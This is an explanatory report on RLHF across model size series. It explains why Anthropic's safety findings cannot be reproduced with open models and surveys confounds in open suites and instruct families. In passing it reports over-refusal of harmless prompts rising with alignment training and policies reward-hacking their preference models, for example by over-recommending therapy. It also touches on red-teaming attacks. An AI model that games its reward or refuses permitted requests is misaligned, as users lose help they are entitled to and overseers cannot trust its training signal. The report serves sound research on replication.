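# The lack of open model series with RLHF at every size, and what it means for replicating safety findings

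## What is RLHF, and what is a series of models of graded sizes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A size series, also called a "ladder" or "suite", is a set of models meant to differ only in size. In 2022 and 2023 the AI company Anthropic built a size series, applied RLHF to each size, and reported how behaviours that matter for safety change with size and with RLHF. Outsiders cannot download those models, so a researcher who wants to check the findings has to find other models or train some.

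### Parameters, pretraining and the base model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the numbers inside this function, which are called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion.

Model sizes in two series may not be directly comparable, because some parameter counts include the embedding tables and others don't. These tables only convert tokens into vectors and back, but they hold a large share of a small model's parameters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) excludes them when it lists Anthropic's seven sizes, from 13M to 52B. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known open size series, names its models by total count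 but recommends the non-embedding count for analysis. Pythia 70M has only about 19M non-embedding parameters, so its nearest neighbour in Anthropic's series is the 13M model, not the 42M one. The two counts are much closer for the largest models, and Pythia 12B has 11.3B non-embedding parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a few hundred billion tokens of text through the model (400 billion for Anthropic's series, about 300 billion for Pythia) and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the internet. Post-training is all later training, and an instruct model is one whose post-training taught it to follow instructions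 and hold a dialogue.

### How RLHF works

RLHF needs a starting model that already produces passable responses. Developers often get one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on example responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) treats SFT as the first of three steps. In Anthropic's main paper on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used context distillation instead of SFT. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if every conversation began with a long prompt of sample dialogues.

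In each comparison, a person writes to the model, sees two responses and picks one. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response at each turn of a conversation. In a separate exercise, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no human-written ideal answer or numerical score.

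**The preference model.** This is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r, at the end of a response. (Many papers call it a reward model.) The difference between two scores translates into a predicted probability that people will prefer response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, because exp(−1) is 0.37 and 1/1.37 is 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Raw scores from different preference models therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

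Training minimises −log P(preferred over rejected), averaged over the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model gives the preferred response a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped and it gives 27%. The trained model is useful but far from perfect. In *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), the best preference model trained on Anthropic's public dialogue data agreed with the human choice on 72% of test pairs.

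**Reinforcement learning.** The language model being trained is now called the policy. It generates a response to a prompt, the preference model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The early RLHF papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. The preference model replaces the crowdworkers in this loop, which makes hundreds of thousands of judgements affordable.

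It also creates the method's characteristic failure. A policy that trains for long enough finds responses that the preference model overrates. Bai and colleagues at one stage had policies that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all, and they put this down to over-optimising for harmlessness. The usual brake is a KL penalty:

total reward = r − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

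KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model). An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. The coefficient λ sets how much each unit of KL reduces the reward. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001, with the KL typically under 100, so the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1 of a point. By the formula above, a gap of 0.1 moves a preference only from 50% to 52.5%, and they suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether. Havrilla and colleagues used 0.005 and reported heavy overfitting to the preference model when the penalty was too weak or the run too long. Two teams can therefore both report using "PPO with a KL penalty" but restrain the policy by rather different amounts.

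A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. If the developer saves checkpoints at intervals during reinforcement learning, they form a series ordered by number of RLHF steps, starting with step 0, the policy before any reinforcement learning. A researcher can then run the same test on each one and see a behaviour appear or fade as the number of steps increases.

### Three methods that are not RLHF

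SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on example responses instead of general text. It trains the model to reproduce those responses, without any examples of worse responses to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF, but without a separate preference model or sampling during training. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. As Huang and colleagues explain, this gives each response an implicit score, β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model), where β is a constant. The policy learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas under PPO it learns from scores on responses it has just generated.

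Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's model of human preferences with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, uses both methods, with RLHF for open-ended quality, where no such checker exists.

The labels on released models need careful reading. The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* takes its prompts from Anthropic's public dataset but its scores from another group's preference model, so it doesn't directly use Anthropic's human choices to train the policy. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of the open model OLMo 2 7B as SFT, DPO and RLVR. OLMo 2 7B is therefore a fully post-trained instruct model that was trained on preference data but never underwent reinforcement learning against a preference model.

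### The grid of size against RLHF

*Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes model suites as families "trained with a consistent recipe across several sizes". Suites aim for this consistency but don't fully achieve it. Pythia comes about as close as any suite has, with base models of eight sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Its learning rate still falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, because large models usually need smaller adjustments.

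Now apply RLHF to each member of a series and save checkpoints along the way. This gives a two-way grid, with size down the side and amount of RLHF across the top. Take as the behaviour how often a model refuses a harmless request. These figures are invented:

| Model size | 0 RLHF steps | 500 RLHF steps | 1,000 RLHF steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 7B | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| 50B | 10% | 20% | 32% |

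Each row gives the effect of RLHF at one model size, which is 4 points for the 1B model and 22 for the 50B. Each column gives the effect of size at one amount of RLHF, which is 6 points before RLHF and 24 after 1,000 steps. The two RLHF effects differ by 18 points (22 − 4), as do the two size effects (24 − 6). A scale-by-RLHF claim concerns this difference, which means that the effect of RLHF depends on model size or, equivalently, that the effect of size depends on RLHF. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) provides a real example, about quality rather than safety, in which larger policies gained less from RLHF when the preference model and training strategy stayed fixed.

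Calculating the 18-point difference requires all four corners of the grid, which are the scores of the 1B and 50B models before and after RLHF. A base-only series supplies just the first column, which shows a 6-point effect of size. A set of finished chat models supplies just the last column, which shows a 24-point effect but not that 6 of those points were there before RLHF. Checkpoints from a single 50B model show that RLHF adds 22 points, but not that the same training adds only 4 at 1B.

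*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references in model output, used open models because companies that sell access to closed models do not offer the base models it needed for comparison. Its only pair of models that share a recipe but differ in size consists of an 8B and a 70B model. The open family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also comes in two main size classes, 8B and 70B, and at both sizes refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rise sharply during the alignment stages. Two sizes are enough to detect a difference, but not to tell whether a behavior increases steadily with size, jumps suddenly, or rises and then falls.

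The rows must also have had the same treatment. If the 50B model in the invented grid had trained on twice as many comparisons as the 1B model, some unknown part of the 18 points would be due to the data. A matched recipe means the same post-training data, method and amount at every size, but that still leaves choices open. Every policy can train against one large preference model, or each can train against a preference model of its own size. Bai and colleagues ran experiments both ways. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for three sizes, which may suit one size better than another, while Havrilla and colleagues varied the rate between sizes, which changes something besides size. Equal numbers of steps also need not move two policies equally far from their starting points. The comparison can still be useful, but "the same RLHF at every size" is an incomplete description without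 a list of what was the same.

### Reproduction and generalisation tests

In the rest of this report, a reproduction repeats a measurement on the original models, while a generalisation test applies the method to other models to see whether the finding holds there. Published papers often use "reproduce" for both. For example, Huang and colleagues present their work as the first open reproduction of a finding from an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, where the gains from RLHF grew with model size. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, and the gains again grew with size. Because these were new models trained from a different base, the work was a successful generalisation test by the definition here.

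The distinction matters most when a result fails to appear. If someone repeats the original test on the original weights and gets a different number, one of the two measurements is wrong. If the number differs on other weights, the original may have been wrong, or it may have been right about its own models and the new ones had different pretraining data, weaker preference labels or too little RLHF. A success on other models is more informative than a reproduction, since it shows that the finding does not depend on one company's recipe.

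### The missing series

Anthropic has not released the grids of models behind several of its safety findings, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no open release that covers the same range of sizes with the same RLHF at each. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce these findings, but they can test whether the findings generalise to models that cover a shorter range of sizes or were trained with a different recipe.

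The nearest open counterpart seems to be the set from Havrilla and colleagues, who trained models of 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 20B with SFT and then PPO on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public data. They used the same 6B preference model and 9,000 steps for every size, and they say they released every model. However, the learning rate varied with size, and the 20B model comes from a different family, GPT-NeoX. A Hugging Face account holds weights whose names fit this set, though they may not come from the paper's own runs. Two of its uploads, reciprocate's *ppo_hh_neox-20B* and *ppo_hh_pythia-125M*, have only a final model on the main branch, with no intermediate checkpoints. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) applied SFT, PPO and DPO to Pythia at 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, also with Anthropic's public data. Its models are better matched but cover a much narrower range of sizes.

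Newer releases have not filled the gap yet. Olmicro, published by the research institute Ai2 on 30 November 2026, has five sizes from 275M to 2.7B parameters, all of them base models. K2 Horizon, a series of six models of up to 375B from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM, deserves a closer look. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the September 2026 release includes training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It would count as a matched series only if all six sizes went through the same RLHF, which still needs checking.

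## How did Anthropic apply RLHF at every size, and what did it hold fixed?

Anthropic's papers describe two overlapping size series. The 2022 series has seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters, and the 2023 series has eight from 810M to 175B, with checkpoints along each RLHF run. Within each series, every size learned from the same pool of human comparisons, but only some runs used the same preference model for every policy. In the 2022 series, nearly all the comparisons were between responses from 52B models. Either the differences in preference models or the reliance on 52B responses could produce a size trend that has little to do with the size of the policy.

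### The 2022 series

Askell and colleagues trained the base models at 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. All seven have the same proportions: the width (the length of the vector that represents a token inside the model) is always 128 times the number of layers. A transformer has about 12 × layers × width² non-embedding parameters, so the count grows with the cube of the number of layers. The 52B model has 64 layers and the 13M model has 4, a ratio of 16, and 16³ is 4,096, close to the 4,000-fold difference in their parameters. Because the proportions are fixed, differences between sizes can't be caused by one model being unusually deep or narrow for its size.

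Bai and colleagues then applied context distillation to every model. They placed the prompt of sample dialogues in front of other text, ran it all through a 52B base model, and recorded the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities, for a total of 350M tokens. Every policy, from 13M to 52B, therefore started RLHF as an imitation of the prompted 52B model.

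Step 0 of this series is therefore the distilled model, not the base model. Comparing a base model with an RLHF-trained one measures the combined effect of distillation and RLHF, and distillation may not affect all sizes equally. Askell and colleagues had already found that the prompt lowers the ability of small models but not of large ones, so part of a size trend could exist before reinforcement learning begins. The distilled model of the same size is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of RLHF alone.

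For the reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 at every size. They set the learning rate at 1% of the pretraining rate, so sizes with different pretraining rates also had different rates in RLHF. The policies were trained on 137,000 prompts from the "static" dataset, collected before the weekly updates described below. Another 369,000 prompts, roughly 73% of the total, were written by a large language model given about ten human examples. The team mixed the two kinds for variety, having found that policies learned about equally fast from either.

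Most of the paper's results rely on the static dataset, which holds about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later in the project, the team also did what it called "online" training, retraining its preference models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons.

These groups of runs did not share all their settings:

| Setting | Main runs | Robustness runs | Online runs |
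| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times PPO reused each sample | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| Comparisons | static | half of static for each preference model | static plus online |

The online preference models also read up to 2,048 tokens of context instead of 1,024. A small policy from the main runs and a 52B policy from the online runs therefore differ in much more than size. Bai and colleagues warn about this. Their separate controlled experiment showed that the fresh data helped at 52B, but the online models still aren't part of the matched series.

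### The 2023 series

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, used models of 810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B parameters. They saved each one at 50 RLHF steps and at every multiple of 100 steps up to 1,000, which gave 11 checkpoints per size and 88 models in total. They varied the amount of RLHF because earlier work had found that, at a fixed model size, it had large effects on tests of personality, political preferences and harm.

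This is nearly the full grid of size against RLHF, and it is much finer than the 2022 series in the range where most released models now fall. However, the grid starts at 50 steps, so it can show the effect of further RLHF but not of the first 50 steps.

The 88 models also come from only eight training runs. Reinforcement learning runs can differ by chance, for instance in which responses the policy samples early. If the 22B run went unusually well, all 11 of its checkpoints would look good, and an outsider might mistake this for a threshold at 22B. Measuring such differences would require a second run at each size, rather than more checkpoints from the same run.

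Ganguli and colleagues compared sizes after a fixed number of RLHF steps, which was 800 in two of their experiments and 50 in the third. But models of different sizes may change by different amounts in the same number of steps. If a 175B policy got as far in 300 steps as an 810M policy got in 1,000, a comparison at 800 steps would show a size effect that was partly a difference in speed. The checkpoints allow a rough check for this, by comparing a small model late in training with a large model early in training. Ganguli and colleagues plot every size at every checkpoint in an appendix, so readers can also see whether a trend at 800 steps holds at 400.

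If the two series were joined into one that runs from 13M to 175B, a jump where they meet could come from a change in the training recipe rather than in size. Both series have models of 810M, 13B and 52B, but the 2023 paper's account of its models doesn't say whether the base models at those sizes or the feedback data are the same. It refers to earlier papers for "some details" of training.

Later in 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues used the same series in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to study whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. For their addition problems, they had to drop the two smallest of the eight models (810M and 1.6B), which didn't reliably give an integer in the requested format.

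### One preference model for all, or one per size

The robustness experiments of Bai and colleagues are the clearest case of "matched" having two meanings. They split the static comparisons into two halves and trained preference models of all seven sizes on each half. They then trained policies against preference models from one half and scored the results with preference models from the other. If a policy had learned to exploit the quirks of its own preference model, its score from the other half should lag behind its score from that model.

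Anthropic applied RLHF at every size under two designs. In the shared design, all seven policies trained against the same 52B preference model. In the tied design, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size, so the 13M policy used a 13M preference model. The tied policies eventually performed poorly when scored by a 52B preference model, and Bai and colleagues concluded that, in general, larger preference models are harder to exploit. They caution that preference models trained on the two halves of the preference data, including the one used for scoring, may share the same blind spots. Even so, the experiment shows that a small policy's results depend on which design it was trained under.

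In the tied design, a step up in size changes two things at once, the policy and the quality of the signal it learns from. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how often a preference model of P parameters, trained on D helpfulness comparisons, agrees with the human choice:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

By this formula, shrinking a model from 52B to 13M parameters lowers accuracy as much as keeping only 1/48 of the comparisons (4,000^(7/15) ≈ 48). If the logarithms are natural, accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points, on a test where guessing gets 50% and the best models get a little over 70%. A 13M policy in the tied design would therefore behave as though it had received far less human feedback than the 52B policy, although the same comparisons were used for both.

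Later work outside Anthropic suggests how the preference model's size can affect behaviour. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied one RLHF recipe with preference models from 7B to 72B. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, while training with the 7B one tended to raise scores by making responses longer. If that pattern held in a series where the preference model grows with the model being trained, responses would get shorter as models grew, and any behaviour that varies with length would seem to depend on model size.

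Whether a larger preference model works better can also depend on the task. *Does RLHF Scale?* compared preference models of 9B and 32B. The larger one did better on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, but the smaller one had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a chat benchmark, possibly because the larger one had fitted the noise in the human choices. So a tied design could exaggerate a size trend on one test and flatten it on another, and it's hard to predict which.

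Anthropic used the tied design, in which the policy and preference model are the same size, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke bad behaviour from models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, and found that the RLHF-trained models got harder to provoke with size. In a footnote, they call the pairing of sizes "arbitrary" and give a 2.7B model with a 52B preference model as an alternative, but defend their choice as a more systematic way to study scale. That's reasonable for studying what happens when a developer scales up the whole system, but less helpful for studying what happens when only the policy grows.

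OpenAI made the opposite choice that year. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters against a single 6B preference model to make the policy sizes easier to compare. Each policy trained for 256,000 episodes. Some settings still varied, including the SFT learning rate, which the team tuned separately for each size.

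| Runs | Policy sizes | Preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues, main runs | seven, 13M to 52B | size not given in the account of the training setup |
| Bai and colleagues, robustness runs | seven, 13M to 52B | 52B for all in one set, same size as the policy in the other |
| Ganguli and colleagues, red-teaming | 2.7B, 13B, 52B | same size as the policy |
| Ganguli and colleagues, self-correction | eight, 810M to 175B | size not given in the account of the models |
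| InstructGPT | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B for all |

The two entries without a size are a problem for replication, because those runs produced many of the results that outsiders would like to check. The red-teaming study says that it used the models from the earlier work and describes their preference models as tied, so the main 2022 runs were probably tied as well. Someone who wants to copy them still has to guess or train both versions.

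### Comparisons from 52B models

Using a shared preference model removes only one of the differences between sizes. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked almost entirely to 52B models, so the preference models learned to rank the kind of responses a 52B model gives. Responses from a 13M model are often garbled or off-topic in ways that seldom occur in that data, so the preference model scores them with little training on which of two such responses people would prefer.

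The red-teaming data is skewed in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness preference models on attacks against a single model, the 52B prompted with sample dialogues. That model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, and no other combination of size and model type received more than 3,081.

Bai and colleagues expected this mismatch to make RLHF difficult for small policies, and they found it interesting that policies more than fifty times smaller than 52B improved at all. Training was less stable for small policies, which they thought was probably due to the mismatch. They stopped some runs early because of instability. In a separate experiment on models fine-tuned for Python code, they couldn't get stable RLHF at 3B, so they left that size out.

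The most likely result is that RLHF looks weaker in small models than it would with suitable data. If a small and a large policy would respond equally well to accurate feedback, but the small one gets noisy scores and the large one gets accurate scores, the large one will have changed more after the same number of steps. A researcher would then see an effect of RLHF that grows with model size, even though the difference comes from the scores. Stopping the unstable runs early adds to this bias if the comparison uses the final checkpoints, since the small policies will also have had less RLHF. This objection therefore applies more to findings that an effect of RLHF grows with size than to findings that it shrinks.

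The bias could also go the other way. A small policy might produce odd responses that the preference model overrates because its training data contained nothing similar. RLHF would then change the small model a lot and the large model modestly, which could hide a real increase with size or even make it look like a decrease.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowers the ability of small models but raises that of large ones, and they say in a footnote that it may have mattered that the feedback came from 52B models. They saw something similar in preference models trained on an older dataset of summaries written by a 6B model. Accuracy changed rather sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they suggest that the size of the model that wrote the summaries may be part of the reason. They didn't test this, but the change came near that model's size, so a sudden change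 may not always reflect a new ability.

Using the same data mixture at every size also affects the comparison between sizes. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M preference model but only 1.5% for the 52B one. A mixture that works well at 52B can therefore work poorly at 13M. If both models are trained on it, the small one may seem unable to be both helpful and harmless, even though it would have done better with a different mixture.

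Researchers could fix the mismatch by collecting comparisons from every size in the series, so that each preference model learns from the kind of response it will score. That would be expensive, and the human data would differ between sizes, which a matched recipe was supposed to avoid. A cheaper check is to repeat the series with comparisons from a small model and see whether the trend changes. If the trend appears with both sources of data, the mismatch probably didn't cause it.

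The 2023 series should be less affected at the small end, because its smallest model has 810M parameters. The paper's description of the models doesn't give the source of the feedback, but if it also came mainly from 52B models, the 175B policy was outside the usual range too, on the upper side.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published a good deal of the material behind the series:

- The helpfulness comparisons were public when the main RLHF paper came out. The paper promised the harmlessness comparisons for later, and the public dataset, hh-rlhf, now includes them.
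- The 38,961 red-team attacks are in the same repository.
- Askell and colleagues published the prompt of 14 sample conversations, and shared their test questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness through BIG-bench, a public collection of tests.

This list doesn't include the base models, preference models, final policies or RLHF checkpoints. The 369,000 model-written prompts don't appear to be public either, so anyone following the 2022 recipe exactly would still have to generate their own. The evidence that the weights stayed private is partly indirect. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, gives no link or licence for Anthropic's assistant models. Ganguli and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues both credit some co-authors with work on "otherwise-unpublished models".

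Bai and colleagues gave a reason for sharing data that doesn't apply to weights. They accepted that language models can do harm, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data", and they called data sharing the easiest way to let others validate results. With the comparisons, an outsider can train preference models of any size and build either a shared or a tied series. But they would need the original checkpoints or training logs to learn which design the main runs used, how far each small run got before it became unstable, or whether a second run at the same size would have come out differently.

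*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) shows what outsiders can do with released material. It used Anthropic's public data and prompts to apply Constitutional AI, a method related to RLHF in which a model revises its own responses according to written principles and AI feedback replaces human feedback on harmlessness. With Llama 3-8B, harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%, and the model partly collapsed because its own revisions were too poor to train on. The paper concludes that small models struggle with this kind of self-improvement and that larger ones don't. The 8B experiment gives some support to the claim about small models, but it can't establish the claim about larger ones because it didn't test any.

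Lanham and colleagues' study of written reasoning is the latest known use of the 2023 series. Anthropic may have reported or released another set of RLHF-trained models in a range of sizes between 2024 and 2026, so a team planning an expensive replication should first search Anthropic's publications from those years.

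## Why can base-only suites and mixed instruct families not test the same claims?

To test whether the effect of RLHF depends on model size without Anthropic's weights, some researchers use a suite of base models, such as Pythia. Others use a family of released instruct models, such as Llama 2 Chat or Qwen3. Neither can show whether the effect depends on size, because base suites contain no RLHF and the developers of most instruct families changed the post-training along with the size. Both are still useful for other questions.

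### Four numbers to estimate

Suppose that a behaviour, measured as a percentage, follows this formula:

y = a + b·log N + c·r + d·r·log N

N is the size in billions of parameters, and logarithms are base 10. The amount of RLHF, r, ranges from 0 for a base model to 1 after the full RLHF run. Since log 1 is 0, a is the score of a 1B base model, and c is the number of points the full run adds at 1B. For every tenfold increase in size, the base score changes by b points and the effect of RLHF changes by d points, so a scale-by-RLHF claim is a claim about d.

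For base models r is 0, so only a + b·log N is left. More base models or more test questions would make the estimates of a and b more precise but would not help estimate c or d.

For finished instruct models, r is 1, so the formula becomes (a + c) + (b + d)·log N, with slope b + d. Testing the base models too gives b, and subtracting b from that slope leaves d.

That subtraction works only if every size was trained with the same recipe. If the small and large models were trained with different recipes, each recipe has its own c and d, so the researcher has four unknowns but only two measured gains.

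| Models available | What they give |
| --- | --- |
| Base models only | a and b |
| Instruct models only, same recipe at every size | the sums a + c and b + d |
| Base and instruct models, same recipe at every size | a, b, c and d |
| Base and instruct models, recipe changes with size | a and b |

Suppose two base models, with 1B and 10B parameters, both show some behaviour 50% of the time. Recipe A adds 5 percentage points at 1B and 15 at 10B, so d is 10. Now suppose the developer instead gives the 1B model recipe B, which adds 15 points at that size.

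| Size | Base model | Recipe A at both sizes | Recipe B at 1B, recipe A at 10B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 10B | 50% | 65% | 65% |

In the last column, both models score 65%. A researcher who also tests the base models will find a gain of 15 points at each size and conclude that d is zero. That is wrong for recipe A, and testing the same four models more thoroughly won't correct it. The researcher would need a 1B model trained with recipe A.

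The error can also go the other way. If recipe A added 5 points at both sizes, but the developer trained the 10B model with a stronger recipe that added 15, the data would show a 10-point interaction where recipe A has none.

### Pythia gives a clean b, up to 12B

Biderman and colleagues trained 16 Pythia models, two at each of eight sizes from 70M to 12B parameters. They trained one set on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

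Pythia put consistency ahead of performance. Every model used batches of about 2 million tokens, four to eight times the usual amount for models under 1B parameters. Every size also had an internal layout that developers generally avoid below 6B. Its developers expected this to hurt the small models, but Pythia did about as well as OPT, an earlier suite from Meta, at equal sizes. Commercial developers have little reason to take that risk, because they want each model to be as good as possible.

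Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every 1,000 steps after that. None of the other suites that Biderman and colleagues compared had more than 30 for every model. Because the checkpoints vary both model size and amount of pretraining, they can show whether the effect of one depends on the other. In one case study, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after 65,000 steps (45% of the way through) and mostly in models with 2.8B parameters or more. The effect of further pretraining depended on model size, which is the same kind of finding as a claim that the effect of further RLHF depends on model size.

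Pythia's design is well suited to the question, but all 154 checkpoints come from pretraining, so none has had any RLHF (r = 0). Others can apply RLHF to the base models, as a few groups have done for some sizes.

The range of sizes is harder to fix. In Anthropic's results, the faithfulness of written reasoning changes direction at around 13B, and the ability to correct bias on request appears at 22B. To see a trend change direction at 13B, you need several models above 13B, and Pythia stops at 12B. Even a perfect RLHF run on all eight Pythia sizes could therefore test Anthropic's results below 13B but not the change in direction. (The formula above couldn't describe that change either, since it assumes a straight line in log N.) The base suites OPT and BLOOM reach 175B and 176B, so researchers can study the effect of size on base models well past 22B, though with far fewer checkpoints.

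Pythia's models also differ in shape, whereas Anthropic's 2022 series kept the ratio of width to number of layers fixed at 128. In Pythia this ratio is 43 for the 410M model, 128 for the 1.0B and 142 for the 12B. The 410M model is unusually deep and narrow, with 24 layers compared with 16 in the 1.0B model, so a small jump between those two sizes could come from shape rather than size.

None of this matters much if the claim is about base models. A base suite is the right tool for testing whether a behaviour already grows with size before RLHF.

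### How recipes change inside instruct families

**Llama 2 Chat.** Meta used RLHF on this family, whose sizes (7B, 13B, 34B and 70B) lie on both sides of 22B, but did not apply it the same way at every size. According to *Llama 2* (2023), much of the RLHF was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the best one. Meta sampled only from the 70B model, fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B's chosen answers, and left the analysis of this distillation to future work.

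Suppose RLHF makes a 70B model flatter its users but would not do this to a 7B model. If the 7B is trained on the 70B's flattering answers, it may learn to flatter too. Both models would then flatter users, as in the last column of the invented example, and the interaction between size and RLHF would be hidden.

For the final version, Meta added a round of PPO whose settings also varied with model size. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models but 0.005 for the 34B and 70B. The heavier penalty should have held the smaller models closer to their starting points, which would tend to exaggerate any effect of RLHF that grows with size. Training the smaller models on the 70B's answers would tend to hide such an effect. I wouldn't assume that the two biases cancel out, and nobody can check without runs that use the same recipe at every size.

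The small models in Anthropic's 2022 series were also trained to imitate a large one, but only before reinforcement learning, so the step-0 baseline already includes the effect of imitation. In Llama 2 Chat, the imitation is part of the RLHF stage, so subtracting a baseline can't remove its effect.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two post-training routes. The flagship models, a 32B and a 235B, went through four stages, including reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The models from 0.6B to 14B, and a 30B model that uses only 3B parameters per token, learned from the flagships' outputs instead. It's hard to assign these smaller models a value of r, because most of what they learned from reinforcement learning came indirectly, through those outputs.

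Among the ordinary models, the training recipe changes between 14B and 32B, and Anthropic's 22B threshold falls in the same gap. If a researcher found that Qwen3 32B could correct its own bias on request and Qwen3 14B could not, the cause might be the size or the switch from distillation to the full four stages.

The choice of recipe also has a measurable effect at a fixed size. In the Qwen team's preliminary experiments, distillation gave lightweight models better scores than the four-stage process and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Developers who see similar gains will probably keep distilling their small models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows that the Qwen team did so for the lightweight models in its next vision-language family.

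According to the same report, the team sampled 16 responses to each query for each model before reinforcement learning and removed queries with a pass rate above 90%. If those responses came from the model about to be trained, as the wording suggests, a stronger model would lose more of the easy queries, so the training data would also differ between sizes even though the filtering rule is the same.

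Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 family has models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all of them learned from a larger teacher model in pretraining and post-training, then went through reinforcement learning. The rewards came from preference models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from checking answers to maths problems. The report describes one post-training approach for the whole family, so Gemma 3 may be closer to a matched recipe than Llama 2 Chat or Qwen3, though this doesn't guarantee that every size got the same amount of training.

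The base models are less well matched because they were pretrained on different amounts of text: 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The estimate of b therefore mixes the effect of size with that of the amount of pretraining. The estimate of d may be affected too, because a model pretrained on seven times as much text could respond differently to the same RLHF.

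N is harder to define for Gemma 4, released in 2026. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the smallest model as having 2.3B "effective" parameters out of 5B in total, because much of the rest sits in extra embedding tables. Another model is a mixture-of-experts that uses only 3.8B of its 26B parameters on any given token, so it is either the second smallest or the second largest in the family, depending on which number a researcher uses. The 12B model takes in images and sound without the separate encoders that the other sizes use. The post-training is similar to Gemma 3's but adds a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

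Of the recent families here, Mistral's Ministral 3 comes closest to what a replication needs. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models at 3B, 8B and 14B, each with a base, an instruct and a reasoning version. Mistral trained all three instruct models using SFT with the same teacher, followed by an online form of DPO. This form is closer to RLHF than ordinary DPO is, because it samples two new responses from the model being trained and uses a preference model to rank them.

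The sizes span less than a factor of five, though, and stop at 14B. Mistral also pruned the 14B base model from an existing 24B model, the 8B from the 14B, and the 3B from the 8B, retraining after each cut. A quirk of the 24B model could therefore appear at all three sizes, whereas each Pythia model was trained from scratch.

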